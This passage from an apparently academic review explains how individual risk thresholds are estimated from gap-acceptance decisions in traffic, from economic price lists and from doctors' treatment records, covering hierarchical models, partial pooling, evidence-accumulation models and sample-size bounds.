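Abhishek and colleagues combine the three assumptions in one queueing model and add impatience. Each driver has a lasting profile, such as an ordinary car or a slow lorry. Within a profile, the critical gap varies at random from one attempt to the next, and it also shrinks with every refusal. In their numerical examples, the shrinkage follows

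next critical gap = m + α × (current critical gap − m),

where m is the time the vehicle needs to merge and α is a number between 0 and 1. With m = 4 seconds and α = 0.9, a driver who needs 6 seconds at first will accept 5.8 after one refusal and 4.7 after ten.

In one example, 90% of drivers need a gap of 5 or 6 seconds at first, and the rest need 10 or 12. With 1,000 vehicles an hour on the main road, 226 vehicles an hour can enter from the side road if nobody grows impatient, and 299 can if α is 0.9. With 250 vehicles an hour on the main road, impatience raises the figure only from 646 to 653, because few drivers have to refuse many gaps. These calculations show how much impatience would matter, but they are not evidence that drivers are impatient, because the thresholds and α are inputs that someone has to estimate first.

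Mahmassani and Sheffi (1981) provided some of that evidence in *Using gap sequences to estimate gap acceptance functions*. Earlier estimates had relied on the first gap each driver faced. Mahmassani and Sheffi used the whole sequence and let the threshold depend on how many gaps the driver had already refused. In its simplest form, such a model is

critical gap = μ + β × (number of gaps refused) + error,

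and a negative β means that drivers become less demanding. They found that the critical gap does fall, on average, as drivers wait.

Observers can easily miss this effect because the people still waiting after several refusals are more cautious than those who arrived with them. In the example of drivers who always need 4 or 8 seconds, now with 600 vehicles an hour on the main road, half of all arriving drivers would accept a 6-second gap. Among those who have refused three gaps, only 22% would, although nobody's threshold has changed.

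*A probabilistic model for pedestrian gap acceptance behavior at uncontrolled midblock crosswalks* (2021) estimates that pedestrians who had waited 10 seconds were about 42% more likely to accept a 3-second gap than those who had waited 30. The study's explanation is that hurried people cross early and cautious people are left waiting. That is plausible, but each pedestrian may also have been growing less cautious. Selection lowers the acceptance rate over time and impatience raises it, so a model that ignores lasting differences between people will tend to underestimate impatience. Selection is therefore an unlikely explanation for the fall in the smallest acceptable gap that Mahmassani and Sheffi found.

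Sharma and colleagues estimated how quickly the threshold falls, assuming that it declines exponentially with waiting time towards a minimum. For four-wheeled vehicles facing an oncoming car or something larger, the critical gap at Kanpur fell from 6.9 seconds on arrival to 4.0 after a 10-second wait. At Bikaner it fell from 6.4 seconds to 3.9. Much of the drop came between arriving and stopping, and the threshold levelled off after about 8 seconds at Kanpur and 3.5 at Bikaner. Sharma and colleagues suggest that drivers judge gaps more confidently once they have stopped. If so, much of the apparent impatience is due to better information, and drivers who have waited a minute are hardly more willing to take risks than those who have waited ten seconds.

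### Separating the two kinds of variation

Daganzo (1981), in *Estimation of gap acceptance parameters within and across the population*, tried to measure differences between drivers and changes within each driver at the same time. In his model, driver i accepts the j-th gap if it is longer than

Tᵢⱼ = μᵢ + eᵢⱼ.

Here μᵢ is the driver's mean threshold and eᵢⱼ is an error drawn anew at each gap. The means follow a normal distribution across drivers, with average μ and standard deviation σ_B (between drivers). The errors have mean zero and standard deviation σ_W (within a driver). Setting σ_W to zero gives the consistent model, setting σ_B to zero gives the inconsistent one, and setting both to zero gives everyone the same fixed threshold.

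With only one decision from each driver, the share who accept a gap of length g is

Φ((g − μ)/√(σ_B² + σ_W²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. This formula contains only the total spread. If σ_B is 1.0 second and σ_W is 0.5, the total is √1.25, or 1.12 seconds. Swapping the two values gives the same total and exactly the same curve, so observing a million more drivers once each would not help.

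Repeated decisions help separate differences between people from changes within one person. Suppose every driver faces two gaps, both equal to the average critical gap, and half of the drivers refuse the first. If the standard deviation of critical gaps is 1.0 between drivers (σ_B) and 0.5 within a driver (σ_W), about 80% of those who refused the first gap also refuse the second, because most of them are cautious. With the values swapped, only 56% do, because many refused the first gap on a passing impulse.

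Roadside recordings are a poor source of such pairs of decisions. Drivers leave once they accept a gap, so the camera records a run of refusals and a single acceptance for each. Many of the refused gaps are so short that anyone would refuse them. Drivers may also lower their thresholds as they wait, so the wait itself can change the second decision.

Daganzo showed that roadside data should in theory be enough to estimate the average threshold and both kinds of variation, but his numerical experiments suggested that maximum likelihood could not estimate all three in practice. He found that if one was known, the other two could be estimated, so he proposed a two-stage method and demonstrated it on 203 drivers.

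A year later, Horowitz (1982) overturned this conclusion in *Statistical Estimation of the Parameters of Daganzo's Gap Acceptance Model*. He proved that, under reasonable assumptions about the true values and the distribution of gaps, maximum likelihood estimates converge on the true values as the data grow. Daganzo's two-stage estimates don't converge in this way. The quantities are therefore identifiable, but 203 drivers may still be too few to estimate them well, since the proof only covers what happens as the dataset keeps growing. Daganzo's difficulties could have arisen because very different splits between σ_B and σ_W fitted his data almost equally well.

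Sharma and colleagues later assumed that all drivers were identical, partly because modelling differences between them would have created estimation problems like Daganzo's. Even with identical drivers, their method needed simulated datasets of 5,000 or more before its estimates became indistinguishable from the true values.

Palamarthy, Mahmassani and Machemehl (1994), in *Models of Pedestrian Crossing Behavior at Signalized Intersections*, applied Daganzo's model to 133 pedestrians in Austin, Texas, who arrived while the signal showed "don't walk". By their equations, the variance was 10.5 square seconds between people and 12.3 within a person, which gives standard deviations of 3.2 and 3.5 seconds. In their discussion they swap the two labels and so report a conflict with Daganzo's findings, which disappears when the labels follow the equations.

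Another weakness of the Austin estimates is that the model treats everyone who waited as looking for a gap, when some people were probably just waiting for the signal. Those who eventually crossed on "walk" had refused more gaps of 10 seconds or longer than those who crossed on "don't walk". Including people who were waiting for the signal raises the estimated threshold and may exaggerate how much people differ in risk tolerance. Palamarthy and colleagues suggest observing the same pedestrians repeatedly and keeping only those who cross against the signal at least once.

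### Errors of perception

Some of the variation within a person may come from errors in perception rather than changes in their threshold. Suppose a driver always wants a gap of more than 6 seconds but misjudges each gap of g seconds by a random amount n. The driver goes when g + n > 6, which is the same as g > 6 − n. Choices alone therefore cannot distinguish a steady threshold with unsteady perception from a fluctuating threshold with perfect perception, and Daganzo's σ_W includes both perception errors and changes in the threshold.

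Sharma and colleagues' perception model shows how easily changes in a driver's threshold can be mistaken for misjudgment. The model multiplies each gap by a random factor that represents misjudgment, so longer gaps produce larger errors. When the model gave drivers a single threshold, the variance of this factor was 0.32 at both junctions. When the threshold could depend on the vehicles involved and the time waited, the variance fell to 0.24 at Kanpur and 0.26 at Bikaner. About a fifth to a quarter of the apparent misjudgment was therefore drivers responding to circumstances that the simpler model left out.

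Perception can also create systematic differences between situations. A vehicle 4 seconds away is 56 metres off at 50 km/h but only 33 metres off at 30 km/h. *Pedestrian crossing decisions can be explained by bounded optimal decision-making* (2024) found that pedestrians were more likely to accept the same time gap when the vehicle was faster. An observer who measured gaps in seconds and ignored speed might conclude that people are willing to take greater risks on fast roads.

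*Modeling human road crossing decisions as reward maximization with visual perception limitations* (2023) reproduced the pattern in simulated pedestrians without building in a preference for speed. A simulated pedestrian with perfect information started to cross at the first safe moment. With limited vision, it accepted longer gaps more often and, for a given time gap, crossed more often when the vehicle was faster. Its estimates of arrival time were more scattered for slower vehicles. Limited vision could therefore be the cause, though people may also simply pay attention to distance.

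### A hierarchical model

A fuller model separates these influences. Let i stand for the person, j for the occasion, such as one morning's drive, and k for a single decision on that occasion. The threshold is then

Tᵢⱼₖ = μ + βxᵢⱼₖ + uᵢ + vᵢⱼ + eᵢⱼₖ.

The population mean is μ. The term βxᵢⱼₖ adds the effects of the situation, such as speed, waiting time and the size of the oncoming vehicle. The personal effect uᵢ is how far this person's threshold usually lies above or below other people's in the same situation. The occasion effect vᵢⱼ lasts for one drive or one sitting and would include the effects of mood, tiredness or being late if nobody recorded them. The error eᵢⱼₖ changes with every decision and includes misjudged gaps.

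For example, suppose the population's mean threshold is 6 seconds. A lorry is approaching, which adds 1 second. The driver is a cautious person, which adds 0.8, but is late this morning, which subtracts 0.5. A small misjudgment adds 0.2, so the threshold for this gap is 7.5 seconds. Without the lorry, the lateness and the misjudgment, the same driver's threshold would be 6.8 seconds.

Statisticians call the model hierarchical because decisions are grouped by occasion and occasions are grouped by person. If the personal effects follow a smooth distribution and the choice rule is logistic, the result is a mixed logit model. A latent-class model instead sorts people into a few types, much like Abhishek and colleagues' driver profiles, and estimates how likely each person is to belong to each type. People may also differ in how strongly they respond to a situation, which the analyst can allow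 for by giving each person their own β.

Estimating every term requires several people, several occasions for each person and several decisions on each occasion. Suppose the standard deviation is 1 second for personal effects, 0.5 seconds for occasion effects and 0.5 seconds for errors. The correlation between two thresholds is then 0.83 for the same person on the same occasion, 0.67 for the same person on different occasions, and zero for different people in the same situation. An analyst can work backwards from these three levels of similarity to the three standard deviations. Filming a driver on only one occasion reveals just the sum of the personal effect uᵢ and the occasion effect vᵢⱼ, however many gaps the driver refuses.

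*Driver behaviour priority type intersections* describes observing the same drivers repeatedly in a simulated experiment and through time-lapse photography, which was used to identify drivers who passed through the same junction on successive evenings. The evening recordings capture real risks and day-to-day changes, but people driving home at a regular hour may vary less than they would across a week of varied trips.

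Many studies include only a personal effect, which is constant for each person, and don't model changes within a person. *Enhancing Safety in Automated Ports* (2026) fitted such a model to the gaps that people accepted when crossing in front of automated vehicles in virtual reality. The variance between participants was 0.006, a standard deviation of 0.08. Time pressure lowered accepted gaps by 0.135 on the same scale, so its effect was larger than a typical difference between people. These figures describe accepted gaps, not thresholds. Without repeat visits, a personal effect also includes each participant's mood that day.

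### Partial pooling

Most people supply too few decisions for a separate estimate of their risk threshold, and using the population average for everyone ignores the decisions they did supply. A hierarchical model uses partial pooling, which places each person's estimate between the population mean and the estimate from their own decisions alone. It moves closer to the latter as evidence about that person accumulates.

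Suppose that the population mean is 6 seconds, people's thresholds have a standard deviation of 1 second, and an analyst could take direct readings of a threshold with an error of 2 seconds. Four readings for one driver average 4 seconds. The weight on the driver's own average is

σ_B²/(σ_B² + σ²/n),

where σ is the error of one reading and n is the number of readings. This gives 1/(1 + 4/4) = 0.5, so the estimate is halfway between 4 and 6, at 5 seconds. With a single reading of 4 seconds, the weight would be 0.2 and the estimate 5.6. With 16 readings averaging 4 seconds, the weight would be 0.8 and the estimate 4.4.

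How fast this happens depends on how much of the variation is between people and how much is within one person. Suppose we have one reading of 4 seconds in each of the two cases that a single decision per driver could not separate. If σ_B is 1.0 and the error is 0.5, the estimate is 4.4 seconds. If σ_B is 0.5 and the error is 1.0, it is 5.6 seconds. A system that confused the two cases would either treat one impulsive choice as a lasting trait or keep ignoring a trait that the person had clearly shown.

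Nobody can read a person's threshold directly, and a decision to accept or refuse a gap gives less information about it than a reading would. Under the normal model, a decision about a gap exactly at the threshold gives about 64% as much information as a reading with the same error. With an error of 2 seconds, this falls to 44% for a gap 2 seconds from the threshold and 13% for one 4 seconds away. Four decisions about gaps at the threshold therefore give as much information as about two and a half readings. If they pointed to a threshold of 4 seconds, the estimate would be roughly 5.2 seconds, compared with 5.0 from four readings. Four decisions about gaps 4 seconds from the threshold would hardly move the estimate from 6.

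Pooling reduces the average error across people, but it can produce large errors for unusual ones. If four readings for a very cautious driver average 9 seconds, the estimate is only 7.5. A self-driving car that accepted every gap over 7.5 seconds on this driver's behalf could often alarm them. Allowing for the uncertainty of the estimate offers some protection. After four readings, the remaining uncertainty has a standard deviation of 0.71 seconds. For the driver with an estimate of 5 seconds, a car would need to wait for a gap of 6.2 seconds to be 95% sure of exceeding the driver's usual threshold. With no readings, it would need to wait for a gap of 7.6 seconds.

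### Choosing which gap to show next

A researcher who controls the gaps, as in a simulator, can avoid wasting trials on gaps that everyone would refuse or accept. For a perfectly consistent driver whose critical gap lies somewhere between 4 and 12 seconds, the best first test is 8 seconds. Each answer halves the remaining range, so five answers narrow it to a quarter of a second.

Real drivers are inconsistent, so one answer never rules out half the range. Zhu and Gu (2020), in *Can Global Optimization Strategy Outperform Myopic Strategy for Bayesian Parameter Estimation?*, describe a method that allows for this by estimating both a critical gap T and a noise level σ for each driver. The probability of accepting a gap d is Φ((d − T)/σ). In their simulation, T could be anywhere from 5 to 10 seconds and σ anywhere from 1 to 5. The computer started by treating all 400 combinations on a grid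 as equally likely. Before each trial, it chose whichever of 25 possible test gaps would reduce its uncertainty most on average. After the driver's answer, it updated the probability of every combination by Bayes' rule.

The best gap to test depends on what is still uncertain. A gap close to T is the most informative about T, but it doesn't help estimate σ, because a driver accepts it about half the time whatever the noise. Gaps some distance above or below T show how quickly acceptance changes with gap size, and therefore how much the driver wavers.

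A researcher can simplify the calculation by choosing the best gap for the next trial alone, with little loss. Planning further ahead could help because a less informative question now might set up a better one later. Zhu and Gu compared the simpler strategy with one that planned two trials ahead, using 10,000 simulated runs of 150 trials for a driver with T = 7 and σ = 2. The two strategies yielded information at almost the same rate, and the longer plan reduced estimation errors only slightly. Tests of vision and memory gave similar results.

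The method is less accurate when a person's threshold changes within a trial or from day to day. In Zhu and Gu's model, T is the critical gap for the first gap a driver faces, so a run of refusals within one trial could lower the threshold while the computer is still estimating it. Starting each trial with a fresh approach to the junction would reduce this problem. If the occasion effect shifts a person's threshold from day to day with a standard deviation of half a second, even unlimited trials in one afternoon would leave an error of about half a second in the estimate of their usual threshold. Spreading the trials over four separate days would cut that error to about a quarter of a second.

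## Controlled experiments on situation, mood and stability

Roadside cameras record uncontrolled traffic, so a hurried pedestrian and a calm one rarely face the same gaps between vehicles. In a simulator, the experimenter can show everyone the same traffic, then add a deadline or replace small vehicles with large ones to see whether people's choices change.

### Hurry, visibility and vehicle size

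*Enhancing Safety in Automated Ports* describes an experiment in which 33 people each crossed a virtual port road eight times, passing through a line of 11 automated vehicles. The gaps between the vehicles lasted 3, 4, 3.5, 5, 4.5, 6, 5.5, 7, 6.5 and 8 seconds, in that order. The crossings differed in weather, daylight, vehicle size and whether stacked containers blocked the view. On some crossings, participants saw a countdown and had 40 seconds to get across.

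The deadline had the clearest effect on accepted gaps, shortening them by about 13%, for example from 6 seconds to 5.2, if its coefficient of −0.135 is on a logarithmic scale. The paper doesn't state the scale, but it is probably logarithmic. If the coefficient were in seconds, its small standard error would imply that accepted gaps varied by only about 0.15 seconds after accounting for the model's other factors, although the gaps offered differed in length by at least half a second. On the logarithmic scale, large vehicles lengthened accepted gaps by 12%, rain by 13%, fog by 10% and darkness by 7%.

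Part of the deadline's effect may come from the experiment's design. The 8-second gap opened at least 45 seconds after the first vehicle had passed, which was too late to meet the deadline. A participant who would normally have waited for it had to take a shorter gap or fail the task. Still, earlier work that the paper cites found an effect in the same direction. In one virtual-reality experiment, hurried children and adults both spent less time watching the traffic and chose more dangerous gaps.

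The order of the gaps also tests consistency. The gaps of 3.5, 4.5, 5.5 and 6.5 seconds each came straight after a longer one, so a participant with a fixed critical gap would never take them. The researchers modelled the accepted gaps and did not use the refusals to bound anyone's critical gap.

A threshold measured in seconds can stay the same while the danger changes. When containers blocked the view, participants accepted gaps of about the same length, but they left the vehicle's path with half a second less to spare before it arrived. Under the deadline, they accepted shorter gaps, but the time to spare fell by only 0.16 seconds, which could be chance.

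On this scale, the small standard deviation between people, 0.08, amounts to about 8% of the accepted gap. This does not show that one threshold suits everyone. The participants were all aged 20 to 28, most were postgraduates, and nearly three-quarters had a background in shipping or transport. The model also adjusted for their age, driving experience, habits and ratings of danger, so the 0.08 excludes differences explained by these factors. Waiting times varied more between people, with a standard deviation of 0.28 on the model's scale, almost twice the effect of the deadline.

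### Trust and perceived risk

In *Wait or cross?*, Ye, Che and colleagues (2026) collected one decision from each of 603 people. Participants watched a video of nine automated trucks passing at 20 km/h, filmed in virtual reality from the kerb. The gaps between trucks grew from 2 to 9 seconds, and participants pressed a button at the last moment they felt safe to cross. They accepted a gap of 5.35 seconds on average, and about a tenth accepted 3 seconds or less.

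If each gap was one second longer than the last, someone who took the 5-second gap had just refused 4 seconds. The average critical gap was therefore probably nearer 4.9 seconds than 5.35. The longer gaps also always came after longer waits, so a person who grew impatient would look the same as one who had been willing to take a short gap all along.

Before the video, participants answered questions about their habits and their trust in automated trucks. Afterwards, they rated the danger of crossing. People who rated the danger one standard deviation higher accepted gaps 0.49 standard deviations longer. Trust had no significant direct effect on the gap, but it was associated with lower perceived risk (coefficient −0.17), which implies an indirect effect of about 0.08 standard deviations (0.17 × 0.49) towards shorter gaps.

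Drivers cut in more closely ahead of Waymo's cars, perhaps because they believe it is safer or perhaps because they are exploiting a car that gives way. The truck results fit the first explanation, since trust was linked to participants' choices only through perceived danger. However, participants rated the danger after choosing, and some may have adjusted their ratings to justify the choice. The researchers also did not vary trust experimentally, so people who trust automated trucks may differ in other ways.

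Questionnaires about habits seem to be a poor way to infer a person's threshold. In the truck study, people who reported being considerate towards other road users accepted longer gaps, but in the port experiment, which several of the same researchers ran, considerate people accepted slightly shorter ones.

### Fear and anger

Lerner and Keltner's 2001 paper *Fear, Anger, and Risk* found that fearful people judged risks pessimistically and preferred safe options, while angry people judged risks optimistically and were readier to gamble. Much of this evidence came from comparing people with different temperaments, but in one experiment Lerner and Keltner induced anger or fear by having participants write about things that provoked it. Participants then estimated how likely various good and bad events were in their own lives, and the angry participants were more optimistic. Lerner and Keltner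 attributed the difference to a feeling of certainty and control that anger brings and fear takes away.

The experiment with induced emotions measured beliefs, so anger may change how dangerous an action looks without changing how much risk a person will tolerate. For example, a driver may believe that each extra second of gap cuts the risk tenfold. If anger then makes every gap look half as dangerous, the driver's critical gap falls by 0.3 seconds with no change in the risk threshold.

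Lerner, Gonzalez, Small and Fischhoff repeated the comparison in a national experiment with nearly a thousand Americans after the September 11, 2001 attacks. Again, people prompted to feel angry judged the risks of terrorism to be lower than people prompted to feel afraid did.

The effects are modest and vary between studies. A 2020 meta-analysis of more than 9,000 people by Wake, Wormwood and Satpute found an average correlation of about 0.2 between fear and caution. If half the people were fearful and half calm, a randomly chosen fearful person would be more cautious than a randomly chosen calm one about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if fear made no difference. The analysis also included people with anxious temperaments and anxiety disorders, so the correlation does not measure the effect of a passing mood alone.

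In Ye and colleagues' truck study, people who reported more aggression towards other road users rated crossing as less dangerous and so accepted slightly shorter gaps. In the port experiment, aggression had no clear effect. Both studies measured how people usually behave, so they provide little evidence about how an ordinarily calm person behaves when angry.

### What response times add

Drift-diffusion models, the most common kind of evidence-accumulation model, use both a person's choice and the time it took, because the choice alone doesn't show whether the decision was hard. They assume that a driver adds up noisy evidence for and against going until the total reaches an upper limit, which means "go", or a lower one, which means "wait". The average speed at which the total moves is called the drift, and the limits are called decision boundaries.

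In the simplest version, the total starts at zero, the drift v is constant, the boundaries are at a and −a, and the noise has a variance of 1 per second. Then

P(go) = 1/(1 + exp(−2av)),

average decision time = (a/v) × tanh(av),

where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped function. If the drift depends on how far the gap t exceeds the critical gap T, so that v = α(t − T), the first formula becomes the logistic choice rule with a steepness of 2aα. A steep curve can therefore mean that the driver perceives gaps clearly, which makes α large, or gathers a lot of evidence before deciding, which makes a large.

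Response times can separate these explanations. Suppose one driver has a drift of 2 and boundaries at ±0.5, while another has a drift of 1 and boundaries at ±1. Both go 88% of the time. On average, the first driver decides in 0.19 seconds and the second in 0.76, because the second gets weaker evidence and needs more of it before deciding.

Psychologists describe wide boundaries as caution, which is different from a low risk threshold. In the simple model, a driver is equally likely to go or wait when the gap equals T, however wide the boundaries are, so someone can deliberate for a long time and still accept short gaps. However, a starting point nearer the "go" boundary makes the driver accept shorter gaps, so T alone no longer describes the threshold.

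Zgonnikov, Abbink and Markkula (2022), in *Should I Stay or Should I Go?*, applied such a model to left turns across oncoming traffic. Sixteen drivers each faced 120 turns in a driving simulator. When a driver stopped at the line, an oncoming car appeared 90, 120 or 150 metres away and 4, 5 or 6 seconds from the junction. The researchers varied the car's speed to pair every distance with every time. Drivers went ahead of the car in 47% of the 1,878 turns that the researchers analysed.

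Both a longer time and a longer distance made drivers more likely to go. But when they went, they took longer to press the accelerator if the car was further away in time. A model with fixed boundaries predicts the opposite, because a longer time gap is stronger evidence for going and should produce a faster decision. Zgonnikov and colleagues therefore made the boundaries shrink as the car approached, since a driver with little time left has to decide quickly. The evidence also changed during the decision, with

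drift = α(time to arrival + β × distance − θ),

where θ is the value at which the evidence switches from favouring "wait" to favouring "go". Two simpler models with fixed boundaries matched the drivers' choices equally well, but not their response times.

Zgonnikov and colleagues fitted the model to each driver separately and found that drivers used different information. Some decided mostly by distance, so a critical gap in seconds would describe them badly. To test the model on new conditions, they fitted it to the group's averages in eight of the nine combinations of time and distance and used it to predict the ninth. Its predictions of response time were worst for a car 150 metres and 4 seconds away, travelling at 135 km/h.

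Deciding to wait involves no action that a simulator can time, so the model had response times only for decisions to go. Fitting the model also meant estimating eight quantities for each driver from fewer than 120 turns. Different combinations of drift, boundary and starting point can fit such data almost equally well.

*Knowing When to Move* (Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 28 publications that used evidence-accumulation models in traffic. Five of the seven that compared accumulation with a fixed perceptual threshold favoured accumulation, although several of them shared authors or data. Evidence that decision boundaries shrink was mixed. *Are you sure?* (2024), a study of left turns, found that response times rose with distance as well as time, so its model's boundaries depend on both.

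Researchers can also use these models to infer how a situation changes behaviour. Bontje and colleagues describe a study in which pedestrians under mental load responded more weakly to evidence about the traffic, and recordings of brain activity supported this account. *A cognitive process approach to modeling gap acceptance in overtaking* (2023) included models whose starting point could depend on the driver's initial speed. Bontje and colleagues report that only versions in which faster drivers started closer to the decision to overtake reproduced all the response-time patterns.

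The evidence is thinner for estimating an individual's threshold. Half of the 28 publications fitted a single set of values to everyone's combined data, and only one added a hierarchical analysis. Bontje and colleagues warn that values fitted to combined data may not describe any one person.

### Price lists as interval-censored data

Economists measure risk attitudes with price lists, a method that closely resembles gap acceptance. Each row of the list offers a choice between the same gamble and a sure sum, which rises from one row to the next. In a field experiment published in 2011, Dohmen and colleagues used a price list with 450 German adults. The gamble paid €300 or nothing with equal probability, and the sure sum rose from €0 to €190 in steps of €10. Participants had a chance of being paid according to one of their choices.

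Suppose someone prefers the gamble to a sure €100 but would rather have a sure €110. Their certainty equivalent, the sure amount they find as good as the gamble, lies between those sums. This is interval-censored data, like a driver's refusal of a 5-second gap in traffic and acceptance of a 7-second one. If F is the cumulative distribution of certainty equivalents across people, this person contributes F(110) − F(100) to the likelihood. If someone still prefers the gamble to a sure €190, we have only a lower bound on their certainty equivalent.

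An economist can convert the interval into a measure of risk attitude by assuming a formula for how much people value money. If the value of €x is x^r, the certainty equivalent of this gamble is

300 × 0.5^(1/r).

An interval of €100 to €110 puts r between 0.63 and 0.69. A risk-neutral person has r = 1 and a certainty equivalent of €150. The list could instead fix the sure sum and raise the probability of winning, which would bound the person's risk threshold directly.

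A price list shows everyone the same offers, and accepting one doesn't end the sequence, so cautious people don't contribute extra decisions as cautious drivers do in traffic. The researcher also sets the width of the intervals between offers. Some people switch back and forth between the gamble and the sure sum, like drivers who refuse a long gap and then take a shorter one. Deleting their data causes the same problem as deleting those drivers' data.

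A threshold measured against a sure sum may not apply when every option is risky. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) discusses an example from the economist Maurice Allais. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet most also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Both choices offer the same exchange, an 11% chance of $1 million for a 10% chance of $5 million, and most people refuse it only when it means giving up certainty. No single value of r can explain both preferences. The paper also argues that hypothetical choices do not predict real ones, which is a problem for setting an AI agent's risk attitude from imaginary lotteries.

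### Stability across tasks and over time

In Dohmen and colleagues' main survey, about 22,000 Germans rated their general willingness to take risks from 0 to 10. In the field experiment, people with higher ratings also tended to demand larger sure sums before giving up the gamble, which is evidence that a simple question can measure actual willingness to take risks. Answers to questions about particular areas of life, such as driving or finances, predicted behaviour in those areas better than the general rating did.

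*Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits* (Frey, Pedroni and colleagues, 2017) compared 39 measures of risk-taking in 1,507 adults. Participants rated their willingness to take risks, reported how often they did risky things, and completed tasks in which they chose between gambles or played games of chance. Their stated willingness to take risks correlated only weakly with their behaviour in the tasks. But the self-reports did share a general factor, meaning that people who described themselves as risk-takers in one area tended to do so in others.

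In *Brain–Behavior Associations for Risk Taking Depend on the Measures Used*, the general factor accounted for 61% of the variation that the statistical model explained. The paper also describes seven factors for particular kinds of risk, including traffic. Among 109 people who retook the tests after six months, scores on the general factor had a correlation of 0.85 with the earlier ones. Scores on many of the tasks were much less stable.

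*A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) confirmed the contrast in data from 579,114 people and 358 measures. Estimated reliability, the share of the differences between people's scores that is not random error, averaged 0.61 for questions about willingness to take risks, 0.60 for questions about how often people took them, and 0.25 for behavioural tasks. It also varied by topic, from 0.91 for reports of smoking to 0.18 for reports of unethical behaviour.

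Reliability determines how far a single score should move an estimate away from the population average, because it is the weight that partial pooling gives to the person's own result. If someone scores two standard deviations above average on a typical behavioural task, the best estimate of their true position is half a standard deviation above average. For the same score on a typical question about willingness to take risks, the best estimate is 1.2 standard deviations above. If errors were independent, a researcher would need about five sessions of the task to match the reliability of one answer to the question.

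The measures also disagree about who is risk-averse, and more sessions would not solve this. Bagaïni and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.17 between measures. Questions about willingness to take risks correlated 0.41 with one another, but behavioural tasks correlated only 0.20, and correlations between different categories were around 0.1 or lower. Poor reliability explained less than 1% of the variation in these correlations, so the measures probably capture different things. *The risk elicitation puzzle* (Pedroni, Frey and colleagues, 2017) likewise reports that people's preference for risk changes considerably with the method of measurement.

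Self-reports can be stable without predicting behaviour. A person may consistently describe themselves as cautious and still cross the road in front of lorries. Bagaïni and colleagues point out that opportunity also matters, since someone without a car cannot drive dangerously. A system that needs to know which gaps in traffic a person will accept should therefore observe their decisions about gaps, and use general questions as a starting point when it has no such decisions.

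### Simulated danger and today's mood

Participants in these traffic experiments could not be hit by a vehicle. Under the D/K rule, where D is how bad waiting is and K is how bad the possible harm is, a smaller K raises the risk threshold. People may therefore accept gaps in a simulator that they would refuse on a road. D is artificial too, since participants may just want to finish the session.

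Simulators may still measure changes better than levels. Doubling D doubles D/K whether K is large or small, so the critical gap falls by 0.3 seconds either way for the driver who believes that each extra second cuts the risk tenfold. This holds only if the deadline changes only D. Real danger may also frighten people or make them pay closer attention, and a countdown on a screen cannot show how they would respond to that.

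Even an accurate average effect may be of little use for one person. The port experiment's model gave every participant the same proportional response to the deadline, although some people may slow down under pressure. An AI system also usually doesn't know who is angry. Suppose anger lowers critical gaps by 0.5 seconds and the system assigns a 20% chance that a driver is angry. It should lower its estimate by the expected effect, 0.1 seconds, which is 0.4 seconds too little if the driver is angry and 0.1 seconds too much if not.

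A system can use decisions from the same day to estimate the occasion effect, the part of a threshold that lasts for one drive or one sitting, without identifying the mood. Suppose the system already knows the driver's usual threshold, and the occasion effect and the error of a single reading each have a standard deviation of 0.5 seconds. If it could take four direct readings that morning, it should move its estimate 80% of the way from the usual threshold to the average of those readings.

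## Professional decisions with recorded outcomes

Records of decisions by doctors, judges and police officers sometimes include the outcome, such as whether a patient was having a heart attack or whether a search turned up drugs. With enough such records, an analyst can measure a threshold as a probability rather than as a gap in seconds.

### Inverse decision theory

Inverse decision theory uses a person's decisions to estimate the relative weight they give to two kinds of error. Kalatu Davies, Richard Swartz and colleagues introduced it in 2005 and 2006 for doctors who decide on treatment from a few test results. Laidlaw and Russell later worked out when it succeeds and how many decisions it requires, using the example of an emergency-room doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack.

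In the treatment formula H/(B + H), H is the harm of treating a healthy patient (a false alarm), and B is the benefit a sick patient loses by going untreated (a miss). Laidlaw and Russell call the result c, the relative cost of a false alarm. A doctor who minimises expected loss treats whenever q, the probability of a heart attack, is at least c, so an observer can infer c from the lowest probability at which the doctor treats.

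The analyst finds the switching point by calculating q for every patient from the records. Suppose the doctor treated everyone at 23% or above and nobody at 18% or below, and saw no patients in between. Then c lies between 0.18 and 0.23, which means the doctor considers a miss between 3.3 and 4.6 times as bad as a false alarm. These data are interval-censored, like a driver's refused and accepted gaps, but a doctor can supply many decisions on both sides of the threshold, while a driver leaves after accepting one gap.

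### How many decisions are enough

To estimate c to within ε, it is enough to have one case in the band of width ε just below c and another in the band just above it. Let p_c be the density of cases near the threshold, so that each band contains a share p_c × ε of all cases. The chance that m cases all miss a particular band is (1 − p_c ε)^m, which is at most exp(−m p_c ε). The chance of missing at least one of the two bands is at most twice that. To keep it below δ, the analyst needs

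m ≥ ln(2/δ)/(p_c ε).

If ε = 0.02 and patients' probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the density is 1, each band contains 2% of patients, and 1/(p_c ε) is 50. If the density near the threshold is only 0.1, each band contains 0.2% of patients and the figure is 500. Multiplying by ln(2/δ), which is about 3.7 for 95% confidence, raises these figures to roughly 185 and 1,850. Laidlaw and Russell proved that no method can improve on this formula by more than a constant factor.

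We cannot infer c from decisions with obvious answers. Nobody would quarantine a traveller who has a negative result from a perfectly accurate test, however much they fear an epidemic. If the traveller has some symptoms and no test result, people who care more about public health may choose quarantine while people who care more about personal freedom do not. When every probability in the record is 0 or 1, p_c is zero, and every value of c between 0 and 1 predicts the same decisions, so collecting more such records would not help us estimate c.

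The formula also works only if the doctor is perfectly consistent. No value of c fits a doctor who treats one patient at 15% and withholds treatment from another at 18%. The analyst could instead fit a logistic curve to the decisions, but halving the error would then take about four times as many cases, compared with twice as many under the formula.

### Decision makers who ignore information

A busy doctor may not use everything in the patient's record. Laidlaw and Russell's first extension covers doctors who use only part of it, when the analyst knows which part. Suppose the full record, including a heart tracing, implies a 90% chance of a heart attack, but blood pressure and heart rate alone imply 10%. If a doctor who considered only those two measurements withholds treatment, an analyst using the full record would conclude that c is above 0.9, while one who knew what the doctor had looked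 at would conclude only that c is above 0.1. Once the analyst replaces q with the probability based on the information the doctor used, the analyst needs the same number of decisions as before.

This extension assumes that the doctor makes the best possible use of the information they consider, and that raising c can only turn decisions to treat into decisions not to treat. Decision rules based on a fixed set of information always satisfy the second assumption.

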